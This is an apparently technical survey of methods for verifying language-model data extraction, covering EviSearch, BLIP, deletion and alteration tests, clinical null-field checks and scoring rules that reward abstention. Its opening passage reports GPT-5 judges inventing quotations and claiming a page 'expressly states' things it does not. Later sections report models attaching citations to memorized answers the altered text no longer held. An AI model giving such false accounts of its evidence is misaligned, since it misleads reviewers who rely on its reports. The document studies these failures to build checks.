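In one example, the claim quotes a court on reading statements "in context", and the substituted page is about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the page and attributed an invented sentence to it. In about two-thirds of its explanations for such misses, GPT-5 claimed that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something it doesn't. These explanations would falsely reassure a reviewer, so a system should require the judge to quote its evidence and have a program search the page for the quotation. A program could also have caught many of the wrong pages directly, because in 92% of GPT-5's misses where the claim contained a quotation, the quoted words were not on the page.

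Under a stricter prompt, the models had to look for any quoted words and require support from that particular page. On court opinions, GPT-5 then caught 68.8% of the wrong pages, up from 55.5%, but it also rejected 16.9% of the valid citations, up from 11.6%. The other models showed the same trade-off to different degrees. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 15 percentage points more of the wrong pages and rejected only one point more of the valid citations, while Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 19 points more and rejected 24 points more.

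### A verifier that answers first

Ahuja, Mulla and colleagues (2026), in *EviSearch*, describe a system from Arizona State University and the Mayo Clinic that tries to prevent this kind of approval. It reads publications on trials of treatments for advanced prostate cancer and fills a table with 133 columns, such as the treatments compared, the patients' ages and survival. Each column has a written definition. The system works as follows:

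1. Two agents, which are models that can search and open pages, extract the values separately and cite a page for each.
2. A verifier reads the cited page and writes its own answer to the column's question. Only then does it compare that answer with the extracted value.
3. A reconciling agent makes its own extraction before it sees the other two. It accepts a value on which all three agree. Otherwise, it reads the cited pages and decides.
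4. Cells on which the agents disagree go to a person.

Suppose a column is for the total number of patients in the trial, and the page lists 500 in the treatment group and 520 in the control group. An agent returns 500, which counts only the treatment group. A judge asked whether the page supports 500 will find the number beside the word "patients" and may well approve it. A verifier that answers the question itself first should get 1,020 and notice the difference.

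The verifier gets whole pages because a single line often isn't enough to check a value. In the benchmark for an earlier version of EviSearch, nearly 47% of the evidence was in tables and figures, where the meaning of a number depends on its headings or axes. The earlier version opened the cited page only when its two agents disagreed, so it didn't check a value when both made the same mistake.

The total of 1,020 is derived, because it doesn't appear on the page. If an agent computes a value without stating its arithmetic, EviSearch keeps the value and shows the reviewer the cited page, but it can't highlight the evidence. This is more lenient than replaying the calculation in code, which would reject a value with no stated operation. The instructions do forbid estimating a number from a plotted curve.

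An agent that leaves a column empty must list the pages it examined. When the reconciling agent settles on "not reported", it must also record what those pages report. The verifier reads only the pages it receives, so its failure to find a value doesn't count as evidence that the publication omits it.

### Reproduced values and correct values

Every value in EviSearch's tables carried a citation, and the verifier reproduced 98.9% of the values from the cited page, but accuracy was 91.70%. Citations and successful checks therefore don't guarantee a correct table, though the seven-point gap doesn't measure how often the verifier approved a wrong value.

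The 98.9% is a share of the values the system returned, while the 91.70% also covers completeness and the cells the system left empty. Suppose a table has 100 values and 33 empty cells. At 91.70% accuracy, the system loses points equal to about 11 of the 133 cells. If the agents wrongly left 11 cells empty, every value the verifier approved could be right. If all the empty cells are correct, the lost points come from the 100 values, and the verifier must have approved most of the wrong ones. The published percentages fit both cases.

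The score is also a model's judgment. Claude Opus 5 compared each cell with a reference answer, without knowing which system produced it, and gave it 0, 0.5 or 1 for correctness and again for completeness. No expert checked every cell. Ahuja and colleagues found that 0.8% of the reference answers contradict the page they cite, and left those answers in place. The scoring rules treat "no" and an empty cell as equivalent in yes-or-no columns, so confusing the two, one of the most common mistakes in medical extraction, doesn't lower the score.

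The verifier also runs on the same model as the extractors, so it may repeat their mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in six small open models, using questions about medical images. When a model that had answered wrongly tried the question again without seeing its first answer, it made the same error or a compatible one 79.0% of the time. All six models also accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers. Current large models reading printed text probably repeat their errors less often, but hiding the first answer doesn't make the second one independent of it.

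Checking with a different model should help. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 models check answers to mathematics, logic and knowledge questions. They measured the benefit as the share of accepted answers that were right, minus the share of all answers that were right. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking those of another model family. The study didn't include document extraction.

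A narrower question can also help. Jin and colleagues had the model compare its answer with a rival answer and identify one visible detail that would distinguish the two. A fresh copy of the model then looked for that detail without seeing either answer. In a preliminary test, this method caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the ordinary check had accepted, but it also overturned 12.1% of the right ones. For the patient count, the question would be whether 500 belongs to one treatment group or to the whole trial.

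### When the verifier rejects a correct value

Ahuja and colleagues tried two rules for accepting an extracted value. The stricter rule required the verifier to reproduce the value. The other required only a citation, and any objection from the verifier went to the reconciling agent, which could overrule it. The table combines two runs, and its percentages are shares of all cells unless noted.

| | Verifier must agree | Citation is enough |
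|---|---|---|
| values dropped after an objection | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| correct values among those dropped | 53% of them | 50% of them |
| cells that an objection corrected | 0.26% | 0.38% |
| cells that an objection made wrong | 0.34% | 0.34% |

Under the stricter rule, the system dropped about three values per publication, and slightly more than half of them were correct. Dropping a wrong value leaves the cell empty, even though the publication may contain the right one. An empty cell may still be better than a false number in a medical review.

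When the extractor is good, it is normal for many of a judge's rejections to be mistakes, because most of the values it checks are right. Suppose a judge has GauntletScore's error rates and checks 1,000 values. If 317 are wrong, as in Brach and colleagues' sample of web extractions, the judge rejects about 245 wrong values and 124 right ones. If only 50 are wrong, it rejects about 39 wrong values and 172 right ones, so the share of its rejections that are mistakes rises from 34% to 82%. Field values may be easier to judge than the sentences in GauntletScore's test, so the real shares could be lower.

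Simple rules can also reject supported claims. GauntletScore includes a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source. It rejected 107 supported claims and caught 29 unsupported ones.

EviSearch therefore uses the more lenient rule, which keeps a value that the verifier can't reproduce but marks it and sends it to review. The mark is useful because only some values in the table have it. Under the stricter rule, every value in the table had the verifier's approval, so the approval didn't help reviewers decide where to look. Under both rules, the verifier's objections caused a net change in accuracy of less than 0.1% of cells, a slight loss under the strict rule and a slight gain under the lenient one.

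### Reviewing the cells where agents disagree

The review queue contains 15.6% of the cells, or about 21 of the 133 in each table. For each cell, the reviewer sees the competing values, the verifier's reading and the cited pages. In one example, the agents disagree over whether the control treatment is "ADT" or "ADT alone". ADT is a hormone therapy, and "alone" means that patients received no other drug with it, so a small difference in wording can reflect a real difference between trials.

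If the reviewer corrected every error in the queue, accuracy would rise from 91.70% to 95.22%. Ahuja and colleagues calculated this upper limit and didn't measure what real reviewers do. Without a reviewer, the complete system was no more accurate than its best single agent, so its advantage is that it shows people which values to check.

Disagreement is a good guide to errors, but it misses more than half of them. The queue accounts for 3.52 of the 8.30 points the system loses. Its cells lose about 23% of their points on average, versus 6% for other cells, so a reviewer finds about four times as many errors per hour in the queue as elsewhere. The remaining 4.78 points equal about six wrong cells per table, and the reviewer has no indication of which cells those are.

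Agents that run on different models should produce a more useful queue. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a review article, cites a system that used GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus to extract trial data. When the two models agreed, 94% of the values were correct, compared with roughly 80% for single models. Both models are old, and part of the difference is because models agree more often on easy values.

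A team can estimate how many errors remain by adding a few randomly chosen cells from outside the queue to each review. At EviSearch's rates, 300 such cells would contain about 17 errors, which is enough for a rough estimate. The reviewer should read the publication before seeing the agents' answer, for the same reason that the verifier does.

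## BLIP: repeating the extraction on the cited text alone

Another way to test the evidence for a value is to ask the model the same question again with only that evidence as the source, instead of having a support judge decide what the passage means. If the model returns the same value, the evidence is sufficient for that model.

In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) describe BLIP, a program from the University of California, Berkeley, that searches for such evidence. They work with journalists building a statewide database of police use of force. The records cover more than 3,500 cases and 1.5 million pages, and the journalists need the names of the officers involved. A model can extract a name from a 35-page file, but the journalists often read the whole file to check the name. An engineer's keyword search made this review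 seven times faster but missed some relevant passages and flagged many irrelevant ones.

### Sufficient and minimal evidence

Let T be the sentences of a document, Q the question, and A = L(T, Q) the answer that model L gives. Let P be some of the sentences in T, in their original order. Lin and colleagues call P a verifiable provenance if

I(L(P, Q), A) = true,

where I tests whether two answers are equivalent. In words, the same model gives an equivalent answer when it reads only P.

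The whole document always passes this test, so the evidence also has to be short. P is minimal if removing any single sentence s changes the answer:

I(L(P \ s, Q), A) = false for every s in P.

P is strictly minimal if no smaller selection of its sentences reproduces the answer, however many sentences are removed at once.

Finding the shortest evidence by brute force is impractical because n sentences have 2ⁿ possible selections, and testing each one takes a model call. Six sentences give 64 selections, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Deleting one sentence at a time takes far fewer calls, but on scientific papers averaging 9,000 tokens it still took over two hours and cost more than 100 times as much as the original question.

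### The search on the services agreement

The services agreement has six sentences, counting the amendment's heading as one:

1. the parties and the date of signing
2. the annual fee
3. the denial of exclusivity
4. clause 7, with its ninety days' notice
5. the heading "Amendment No. 1, 10 January 2026"
6. the replacement of "ninety (90)" with "sixty (60)"

Suppose the model is given all six sentences and correctly returns a notice period of 60 days. BLIP then searches for the evidence in two phases. In the pruning phase, it divides the text into blocks, ranks them by similarity to the question and answer, and adds them one by one until the model returns 60 days again. In the refinement phase, it tries deleting each remaining sentence, starting from the end, and repeats this until no more can be deleted without losing the answer. The table uses three blocks of two sentences and assumes that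 the block containing clause 7 ranks first and the amendment second.

| Call | Sentences the model reads | Answer | What BLIP does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 4 | 90 | adds the next block |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60 | starts deleting |
| 3 | 3, 4, 5 | 90 | keeps 6 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 6 | 60 | drops 5 |
| 5 | 3, 6 | null | keeps 4 |
| 6 | 4, 6 | 60 | drops 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 90 | keeps 6 |
| 8 | 6 | null | keeps 4 |

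After eight calls, BLIP returns clause 7 and the replacement sentence, which are exactly what a reviewer needs. This result depends on the model returning null in calls 5 and 8. Because the question is about a notice period, a model given only "sixty (60)" might return that as a guess. BLIP would then drop clause 7 and return only the replacement sentence, which doesn't mention notice.

On longer documents, BLIP uses 20 blocks. If about eight aren't enough to reproduce the answer, it switches to a binary search for the number it needs. When more than ten sentences remain for refinement, it deletes one, then two, then four at a time, and goes back to one after a failed deletion. Deleting from the end keeps the beginning of the prompt the same from call to call, which lowers the cost because providers charge less for text they have just processed.

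### Why adding sentences should not change the answer

Deleting one sentence at a time can stop too early. A selection may be minimal, meaning that it no longer reproduces the answer if any one sentence is removed, even though a much smaller part of it would also reproduce the answer.

This can't happen if the task is strongly monotonic, meaning that once some sentences are enough to reproduce the answer, adding more sentences from the document never changes it. Suppose BLIP returned P, and a smaller selection inside P also worked. Removing a sentence outside the smaller selection would leave that selection intact, so the answer would stay the same and BLIP would have removed the sentence. In tests on three datasets, Lin and colleagues added random sentences to minimal evidence, and the answer stayed the same 88% to 94% of the time, depending on the model.

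They also define a weaker condition, which holds for 97% to 99% of tasks. It requires only that, from any selection that works, the other sentences can be added back one by one in some order without changing the answer. Their proof that minimal evidence is then strictly minimal assumes that this order passes through the selection BLIP returned, which the definition doesn't require. Suppose a text has four sentences and the answer comes back only from {1}, {1, 4}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 2, 3} and the full text. The weaker condition holds, but if BLIP deletes sentence 4 first, it stops at {1, 2, 3} and never reaches {1}. This matters little, since the evidence is still sufficient and the reviewer only has to read two extra sentences.

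### How well models name their own evidence

Lin and colleagues also gave models numbered sentences and asked which ones contributed to an answer. On average across five datasets, the sentences that the model named reproduced the answer in 74% of cases for GPT-4o, 65% for GPT-4o mini and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. These are old models, and current ones would probably do better.

Evidence that fails this test is sometimes still enough for a human reviewer to confirm the value. In a small user study, people understood that "we employed 29,239 people" referred to Amazon, while the model needed another sentence that named the company.

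BLIP returns only text that has passed the test, so its evidence reproduced the answer in every case on all seven datasets. The informative results are the length of the evidence and the cost of finding it, which the table gives for five datasets, using GPT-4o mini and the recommended settings. The cost is relative to asking the original question, so a cost of 1.4 means that the question and the search together cost 2.4 times as much as the question alone.

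| Dataset | Documents | Average length in tokens | Evidence, as share of text | Cost of search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qasper | scientific papers | 8,972 | 3.3% | 1.3 |
| NL_DEV | Wikipedia articles | 7,957 | 4.6% | 1.1 |
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia passages | 1,233 | 7.9% | 1.1 |
| CUAD | contracts | 9,964 | 2.8% | 1.4 |
| PubMedQA | biomedical research | 891 | 11.3% | 1.2 |

The other two datasets consist of questions about large tables of films and restaurants, and the correct rows for each question are known. BLIP's evidence always included those rows, and for at least 96% of the questions in each group it included nothing else. Lin and colleagues don't report the size or cost of the evidence for these tables.

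Eight people rated BLIP's evidence 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.1 for passages chosen by similarity. One complaint was about a police report where the evidence listed a reporting officer under "Use of force details". The model interpreted this as the officer having used force, but readers couldn't tell whether the officer had.

### Reproducing a wrong answer

BLIP's guarantee doesn't depend on the original answers being correct, and Lin and colleagues don't report how many were. Suppose the model overlooks the amendment and gives the notice period as 90 days. BLIP starts with sentences 3 and 4, gets 90 again and drops sentence 3. The remaining evidence is clause 7 alone, which is sufficient and minimal. A reviewer won't see the amendment, because BLIP removed it when the model gave the same wrong answer without it.

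A few extra calls can catch this error. The program can add other relevant passages to the evidence, one at a time, and repeat the extraction. Given only clause 7 and the replacement sentence, the model will probably answer 60. A changed answer shows that the passages conflict, so the field should go to a reviewer. This works only if the program finds the amendment.

Several other things can make the test misleading:

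- **Memorized answers.** If the model already knows a company's head office, it may give the right city whatever evidence it reads. The program can check for this by asking the question with no text at all. If the same value comes back, the test says nothing about the evidence.
- **Variation between runs.** Lin and colleagues asked the same questions 50 times with the randomness setting at zero. After they grouped equivalent answers, the most common one made up 97% to 99.8% of the runs. BLIP makes many calls, so rare changes add up. If 1% of calls gave a stray answer, a search with 20 calls would have an 18% chance of at least one. A stray answer can leave in an unnecessary sentence or remove a necessary one, so it is worth testing the final evidence again.
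- **The equivalence judge.** BLIP uses a model to decide, for example, that "2012" and "year 2012" are the same answer. Such judges were right about 94% of the time on 2,000 pairs of general sentences. For dates, numbers and yes-or-no fields, a program can compare normalized values instead. Names and descriptions may still need a judge.

The test is nearly useless for nulls. The agreement has no governing-law clause, so the model should return null whether it is given the full text or no text, which makes the empty selection sufficient and minimal. The empty selection would be equally sufficient if the agreement had such a clause and the model missed it. The same problem affects `exclusivity` if the model answers false whenever it finds nothing on the subject.

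### Deleting the cited text

The reverse test removes the evidence and keeps the rest of the document. If the value stays the same, the model didn't need that evidence. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, combine the two tests in a score. Let C be the full text, E the cited sentences and r the model's statement:

- drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C \ E)
- hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

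The drop is large if deleting the evidence makes the statement much less likely, and the hold is high if the evidence alone keeps it likely. Their sum is log p(r | E) − log p(r | C \ E). If the model gives the statement a probability of 0.8 from the evidence alone and 0.1 without it, the sum is log 8, or about 2.1.

Chuang and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model propose up to ten sets of citations for each statement and kept the set with the highest score. On HotpotQA, citation quality rose from 64.1 to 68.8 out of 100. Scoring only by how much the statement's probability dropped when the cited text was removed gave 66.6, and scoring only by how well it held when the cited text was all that remained gave 67.0. The score requires the model's probabilities, which some hosted services don't provide, but a program can always compare the answers without them.

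A deletion test needs a control, because removing any text might change an answer. In *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026) tested an agent that answers questions by exploring a network of linked facts. Removing the items it had cited lowered its accuracy from 76% to 36%, while removing the same number of other items gave 84%, so the citations mattered. With only the cited items, the agent scored 68%, and two versions with stricter citation rules fell to 28% and 24%. Accuracy dropped partly because the agent uses uncited items to find its way to the evidence. The test had only 25 questions, so each one counts for four percentage points.

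The program should count only a change in the field's value, not a change in the citations. *ProvenAI* (2026) gives an example in which a model correctly said that two film directors had the same nationality and cited the right two documents. Removing one of the cited documents had little effect, but removing any of seven uncited ones changed the answer or its citations.

If the model can return null, it often does so when the supporting text is deleted. *EviScope* (Deswal, 2026) removed the supporting passages for 40 questions, and Gemini 3.5 Flash declined to answer any of them. When the study instead kept the supporting passages and added one that contradicted them, the model answered two of the questions without mentioning the conflict.

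Repeated values cause false alarms. A contract may name the supplier on every page, so deleting one mention won't change the extracted value even if the model relied on that mention. Deletion also can't detect an outdated value. If the model answers with an outdated 90 from clause 7 and the program deletes that clause, the model may switch to 60 or null, which seems to confirm that clause 7 was the right evidence. A switch to 60 is still a useful warning because it shows that the document contains a competing value.

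### Altering the cited text

A program can also change the value in the document and check whether the extracted value changes too. If "£48,000" becomes "£60,000" and the model still returns 48000, the value came from memory or from another copy in the document that the program failed to change.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) used this test on six open models with up to 14 billion parameters. They replaced a value, usually a date, in passages about well-known subjects. In 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases that gave a clear result, the model repeated the original value. The four larger models attached a citation to 89% to 100% of these memorized answers, even though the altered passages no longer contained them.

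Abbas and colleagues found that entailment models couldn't distinguish memorized answers from those based on the text, and they conclude that support checks can't detect the difference. That is true for an ordinary document, where the text supports any memorized value that agrees with it. But the altered passages contradicted the memorized answers, so a good support check should have rejected those answers. For one model, the cited passage lacked the value in all 35 memorized answers, so a string search would have caught every one. The result therefore probably reflects the weakness of those entailment models more than a limit of support checks in general.

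A memorized value that agrees with the document is still grounded. But a model that relies on memory can give a wrong value when the next document differs from what it remembers, for example because a company has moved. Two other studies suggest that such errors are uncommon in extraction. *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* (2025) changed figures from company filings in 100 questions, and six models gave the answer that fitted the altered figures 99.7% of the time. With the original figures left in as decoys, they did so 99.5% of the time.

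In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the names, numbers and dates in 100 Wikipedia excerpts with fictitious ones. When the answer was stated in the text, all nine models did worse on the fictitious versions, by 1.9 to 9.3 percentage points, though the drop was statistically clear for only six. At most 1% of the wrong answers repeated the real fact. Familiar names seem to help models read a text, even when the models don't copy the answer from memory. But replacing every name also removes a cue that might prompt a model to recall the real fact, so this test may miss some cases where models answer from memory.

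When Abbas and colleagues altered passages, they at first left the titles unchanged, which roughly doubled the apparent rate of memorized answers. Implausible changes also raise the rate. A 7-billion-parameter model kept the original date 4.6% of the time when they moved dates by 2 to 5 years, and 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. The program should therefore change every copy of a value and choose a plausible replacement.

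It should also run the unedited document as a control. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, copied four words of a model's answer into another passage to see whether the model would then cite that passage. In one version of the test, the model had cited those passages every time before the edit and cited them 79% to 90% of the time afterward. In another version, it never cited the passages before the edit, and adding the words led it to cite them in 9% to 15% of cases on Wikipedia questions.

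For the services agreement, a developer could make these changes:

| Field | Change to the document | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| supplier | "Northgate Labs Ltd" becomes "Westbrook Labs Ltd" | Westbrook Labs Ltd |
| annual_fee | "£48,000" becomes "£60,000" | 60000 |
| monthly_fee | the same change | 5000 |
| exclusivity | delete "not" | true |
| notice_days | "sixty (60)" becomes "forty-five (45)" | 45 |

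One altered copy can test all five fields in a single extra extraction, so comparing models this way on a sample of documents before deploying them takes little extra compute.

The choice of passage matters most for the notice period. If the model wrongly answers 90 and the developer changes clause 7 to "eighty (80)", the answer will probably become 80, which makes the model look reliable. Changing the amendment exposes the error, because the answer stays at 90 when it should become 45. The developer therefore has to alter every passage that should affect the value, including those the model didn't cite.

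## The Essen lymphoma registry: checking empty fields

Most grounding checks can't be applied to an empty field, because a null has no quotation to match and no cited passage to show a support judge. A reviewer has to read the whole document to confirm that a null is correct, since the missing value could appear on any line.

*Configurable Clinical Information Extraction with Agentic RAG* (Çinar-Koraş, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually detailed figures on how often empty fields are correct. It describes ACIE, a system at University Medicine Essen, a German hospital. For each field, an agent running on Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, an open model, searches everything the hospital holds on a patient. The agent can search by meaning, list documents with short previews, open a document, or look up structured data such as laboratory results. It then returns an answer with its source passages or leaves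 the field empty.

The team tested ACIE on a registry of lymphoma patients, using a form that doctors had designed before the system existed. The system had 74 fields to fill for each of 99 patients, which makes 7,326 answers. One of two nuclear-medicine physicians checked each answer against the hospital's clinical systems.

### Which empty fields were wrong

The table shows how many answers of each type the physicians accepted, starting with the type whose nulls were least reliable.

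| Type of field | Fields left empty | Nulls accepted | Values returned | Values accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| date | 202 | 69.8% | 392 | 91.8% |
| free text | 178 | 97.8% | 119 | 93.3% |
| numerical | 678 | 98.4% | 213 | 98.1% |
| table | 92 | 98.9% | 205 | 71.2% |
| categorical | 1,563 | 99.1% | 2,892 | 98.3% |
| yes-or-no | 173 | 99.4% | 619 | 98.4% |
| all | 2,886 | 96.8% | 4,440 | 96.4% |

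Of the 2,886 empty fields, 92 should have had a value, and 61 of those were dates. Excluding date fields, 98.8% of the empty fields were correctly empty.

Dates did badly partly because ACIE missed more of them. It left 61 of about 453 existing dates empty (13%), compared with 11 of about 224 existing numbers (5%). That difference in miss rates, less than threefold, explains only part of why an empty date was 19 times as likely to be wrong as an empty number. The rest comes from how often the record contained a value. Three quarters of the numerical fields had no value in the record, so most of the fields ACIE left empty there were bound to be right. Most of the dates did exist, so there were few that ACIE could correctly leave empty.

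A developer can therefore find suspicious nulls without reading the documents, by checking the fields that are usually filled. Three of the form's six date fields take the date of an event or, if it hasn't happened, of the last follow-up, such as "date of death or last follow-up". Nearly every patient should have one or the other. These three fields account for 77 of the 93 rejected dates, so they must contain at least 45 of the 61 wrong empty dates. Flagging every null in them would have caught at least about half of all the wrong nulls. It would probably also raise false alarms, since the physicians accepted more empty dates than the optional fields can account for.

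### No hallucinations, but 253 rejections

The physicians rejected 253 answers, labelling 221 of them "incorrect value" and none "hallucinated". The "hallucinated" label covered only content that the cited source didn't support. If ACIE cited a real scan report but took the date of the wrong scan, that counted as an incorrect value, so a hallucination rate of zero doesn't show that the values were correct.

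The labels also undercount the wrong nulls. The physicians used "missed extraction" only nine times, although 92 of the rejected answers were empty fields. They must have given most of the others a different label, usually "incorrect value". Misses make up 3.6% of the rejections when counted from the labels, but 36% when counted from the system's output. Counting from the output is safer.

The overall acceptance rate of 96.5% also needs a baseline. Suppose a system did nothing and returned null for every field. It would be right wherever the physicians accepted an empty field, which is 2,794 times. It would also be right in the one case where ACIE returned a value for a field that should have been empty. That makes

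(2,794 + 1) / 7,326 = 38%.

For the numerical fields alone, it would be right about 75% of the time.

### Reviewers who see the system's answer

The physicians saw ACIE's answer before they judged it, which may have made them more likely to accept it. Çinar-Koraş and colleagues acknowledge this risk, known as automation bias, and name mandatory review of the source passages as a safeguard. That helps with returned values, but an empty field has no source passage to review, so the physician has to decide how long to search. In a random sample of 10,000 of the hospital's patients, the median patient had 52 documents, not counting duplicates, and the top 1% had at least 937. The physicians said they finished each patient about three times faster with ACIE, so they presumably didn't read every record in full to confirm each empty field.

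If the physicians missed as many wrong nulls as they caught, the share of correct nulls would fall from 96.8% to 93.6%. Only one physician judged each field, so there is no second opinion to compare.

In *EndoExtract*, Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026) heard similar worries in a workshop with four experts who tried a system for extracting data from ultrasound reports on endometriosis. The system highlights the evidence for a value, which let reviewers skim, but one of the main concerns was that highlights and automatic checks could give false reassurance and encourage people to skim too much and miss errors. The workshop did not measure whether this happens.

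The workshop also preferred blank fields to unsupported values, treating a blank as an honest sign that evidence was absent, and asked for the interface to mark the blanks. Marking them matters because EndoExtract requires people to review only the five fields that call for clinical judgment. Review is optional for the more than 150 measurements it also extracts, so if it misses one, nobody has to look at the resulting blank.

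A hospital could measure this bias by replacing 50 confirmed values with nulls and counting how many a reviewer restores. If the reviewer restores 40, reviewers catch about 80% of wrong nulls, and the 92 found in Essen would suggest a true total of about 115.

### Scores that reward silence

Benchmarks differ in how they treat an empty answer. In Contextual AI's ExtractBench, Ferguson and colleagues distinguish between a value, an explicit null, and a key missing from the output. The distinction helps with diagnosis because an explicit null is an answer, while a missing key may only mean that the model skipped the field or ran out of space.

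In LlamaIndex's ExtractBench, Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues treat a missing key as a null. They give a correct null the same credit as a correct value, and a wrong null the same penalty as a wrong value. This is fair to systems that leave blank fields blank, but it also gives credit to a system that never processed the document. On a form with 40% of its fields blank, an empty JSON object would score 40%. A developer can avoid this by rejecting any record with missing keys before scoring it.

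Scoring only the values that a system returns creates a worse problem. The table compares ACIE's actual results with those it would have had if it had left every date and table field empty, or returned null for every field. Every rejection counts as an error.

| Share that is right | ACIE | Null for all dates and tables | Null everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| of returned values | 96.4% | 98.2% | no values to score |
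| of all fields | 96.5% | 89.6% | 38.2% |
| of fields that have a value | 94.4% | 83.3% | 0% |
| of fields that have none | 99.96% | 99.96% | 100% |

Leaving out the dates and tables would discard 506 correct values but raise the score on returned values by almost two points. The last two rows are the most informative pair because a system that returns null for every field can't score well on both.

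Ferguson and colleagues' results include a real case of the same effect at the level of whole documents. GPT-5, a model from 2025, had the highest accuracy of the six models on valid outputs, at 80.4%, but it returned usable output for only 13 of the 35 documents. Counting all the documents, it got 4.0% of fields right, compared with 6.9% for Gemini 3 Flash. Ferguson and colleagues warn that GPT-5 succeeded mostly on the easiest documents.

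### When a value is worth the risk

A developer can discourage both guessing and silence by choosing what each outcome earns. Suppose a right value earns 1 point, a wrong value loses c points, and a null earns 0. If a value has a probability p of being right, returning it earns on average

p − c(1 − p).

This is more than the 0 points for a null when p(1 + c) > c, or

p > c / (1 + c).

The model should return a value when p is above 1/2 if c = 1, but only when p is above 3/4 if c = 3. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to the date of signing counting as the effective date. With c = 1, returning the date scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, so the model should return it. With c = 3, the average is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so null is better. The developer should choose c based on how many right values are worth giving up to avoid one wrong one.

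*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same rule in reverse. The prompt states a threshold t, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. For t = 0.75 that is 3 points, although the paper prints 2.

If every null earns b points, a value's expected score has to exceed b instead of 0, so the threshold rises to (b + c)/(1 + c). With c = 3 and b = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. If b reaches 1, a null always scores at least as well as a value, so the best policy is to return null for every field.

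Giving credit only when the null is correct makes more sense. Let q be the probability that the document gives no value for the field. If a correct null earns 1 point and a wrong null earns 0, a null earns q on average, and the threshold becomes (c + q)/(1 + c).

| Wrong value | Null | Return a value when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| −3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| −3 | 1 if correct, otherwise 0 | (3 + q)/4 |
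| 0 | 1 if correct, otherwise 0 | q |

The last row matches how LlamaIndex's benchmark scores a single field, and it still encourages some guessing. Suppose a model's best candidate has a 40% chance of being right, and the document has a 35% chance of giving no value and a 25% chance of giving some other value. Under this rule, the candidate is the best answer, although it is probably wrong. If a wrong value lost 1 point, the threshold would be 0.675 and the model should return null.

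Null means "I'm not sure enough to answer" when the rules give every null the same credit, and "the document gives no value" when they credit only correct nulls. If a record uses null for both, its users can't tell which is meant, so a schema should have a separate way to mark an uncertain field and send it to a reviewer.

A threshold also works only if the model can estimate p and acts on the estimate. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule and notes that the incentive doesn't give the model a true probability. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on trivia questions, with the rule stated in the prompt. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5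 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

Larger models may do better. Moon cites an experiment in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, though at 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored worse than if they had always abstained. A program can instead apply the threshold to the model's confidence score. The developer should calibrate that score on documents like the ones the system will process, because in Moon's tests calibration on one set of questions transferred poorly to another.

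### What can stand behind a null

A null is more credible if it comes with a record of the search. EviSearch's agents have to list the pages they examined. The record should also show which files the system received, which pages it couldn't read, and which documents the agent read in full and which it only previewed. ACIE's agent, for example, chooses which documents to open from previews made up of the passages that best match its query, so it may never open a document if the preview leaves out the relevant line.

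A program can also search the whole document for other ways of expressing the field, as VERGE does before it accepts a "no". For `governing_law`, the list might include "governed by", "construed in accordance with", "laws of" and "jurisdiction". Their absence from the services agreement supports the null. Any match should go to a support judge, since a contract can mention a jurisdiction without choosing its law. The list has to cover the terms that writers use. The radiologists in Li and colleagues' study variously wrote "lesion", "mass" and "nodule".

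A second extractor can catch some of the remaining misses. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues built part of their answer key this way, running several extraction systems from different model families on each real document and provisionally accepting a null only if all of them returned it. Agreement makes a null more likely to be right but doesn't prove it, because even unrelated systems tend to overlook the same faint stamp or footnote.

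None of these methods measures how often the extractor misses a value. To do that, a developer can add values to documents that lack them, for example by inserting "The laws of Scotland govern this Agreement" into 50 contracts without such a clause. If the extractor returns null for four of them, its miss rate is about 8%. The developer should vary the wording and position, since a clause with its own heading is easier to find than half a sentence in a schedule.

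The chance that a null is wrong also depends on how common the clause is. Suppose the extractor misses 8% of governing-law clauses and never reports one that isn't there.

| Contracts with the clause | Wrong nulls per 1,000 contracts | Right nulls per 1,000 contracts | Share of nulls that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 800 | 2% |
| 60% | 48 | 400 | 11% |
| 95% | 76 | 50 | 60% |

The same extractor can thus produce nulls that are nearly always right for one field and mostly wrong for another.

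Synthetic documents make planting possible on a larger scale. *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) generates each document and its answer key from the same data, so the key doesn't depend on an annotator finding every value. In LlamaIndex's earlier benchmark, which includes synthetic lists, Gemini 3.5 Flash had an average precision of 83.7% on documents of more than 50 pages but a recall of only 26.5%. It had left out whole rows. A missing row is even harder to notice than a null because it leaves no empty field to check. Comparing the number of extracted rows with a count or total printed in the document can reveal the omission.

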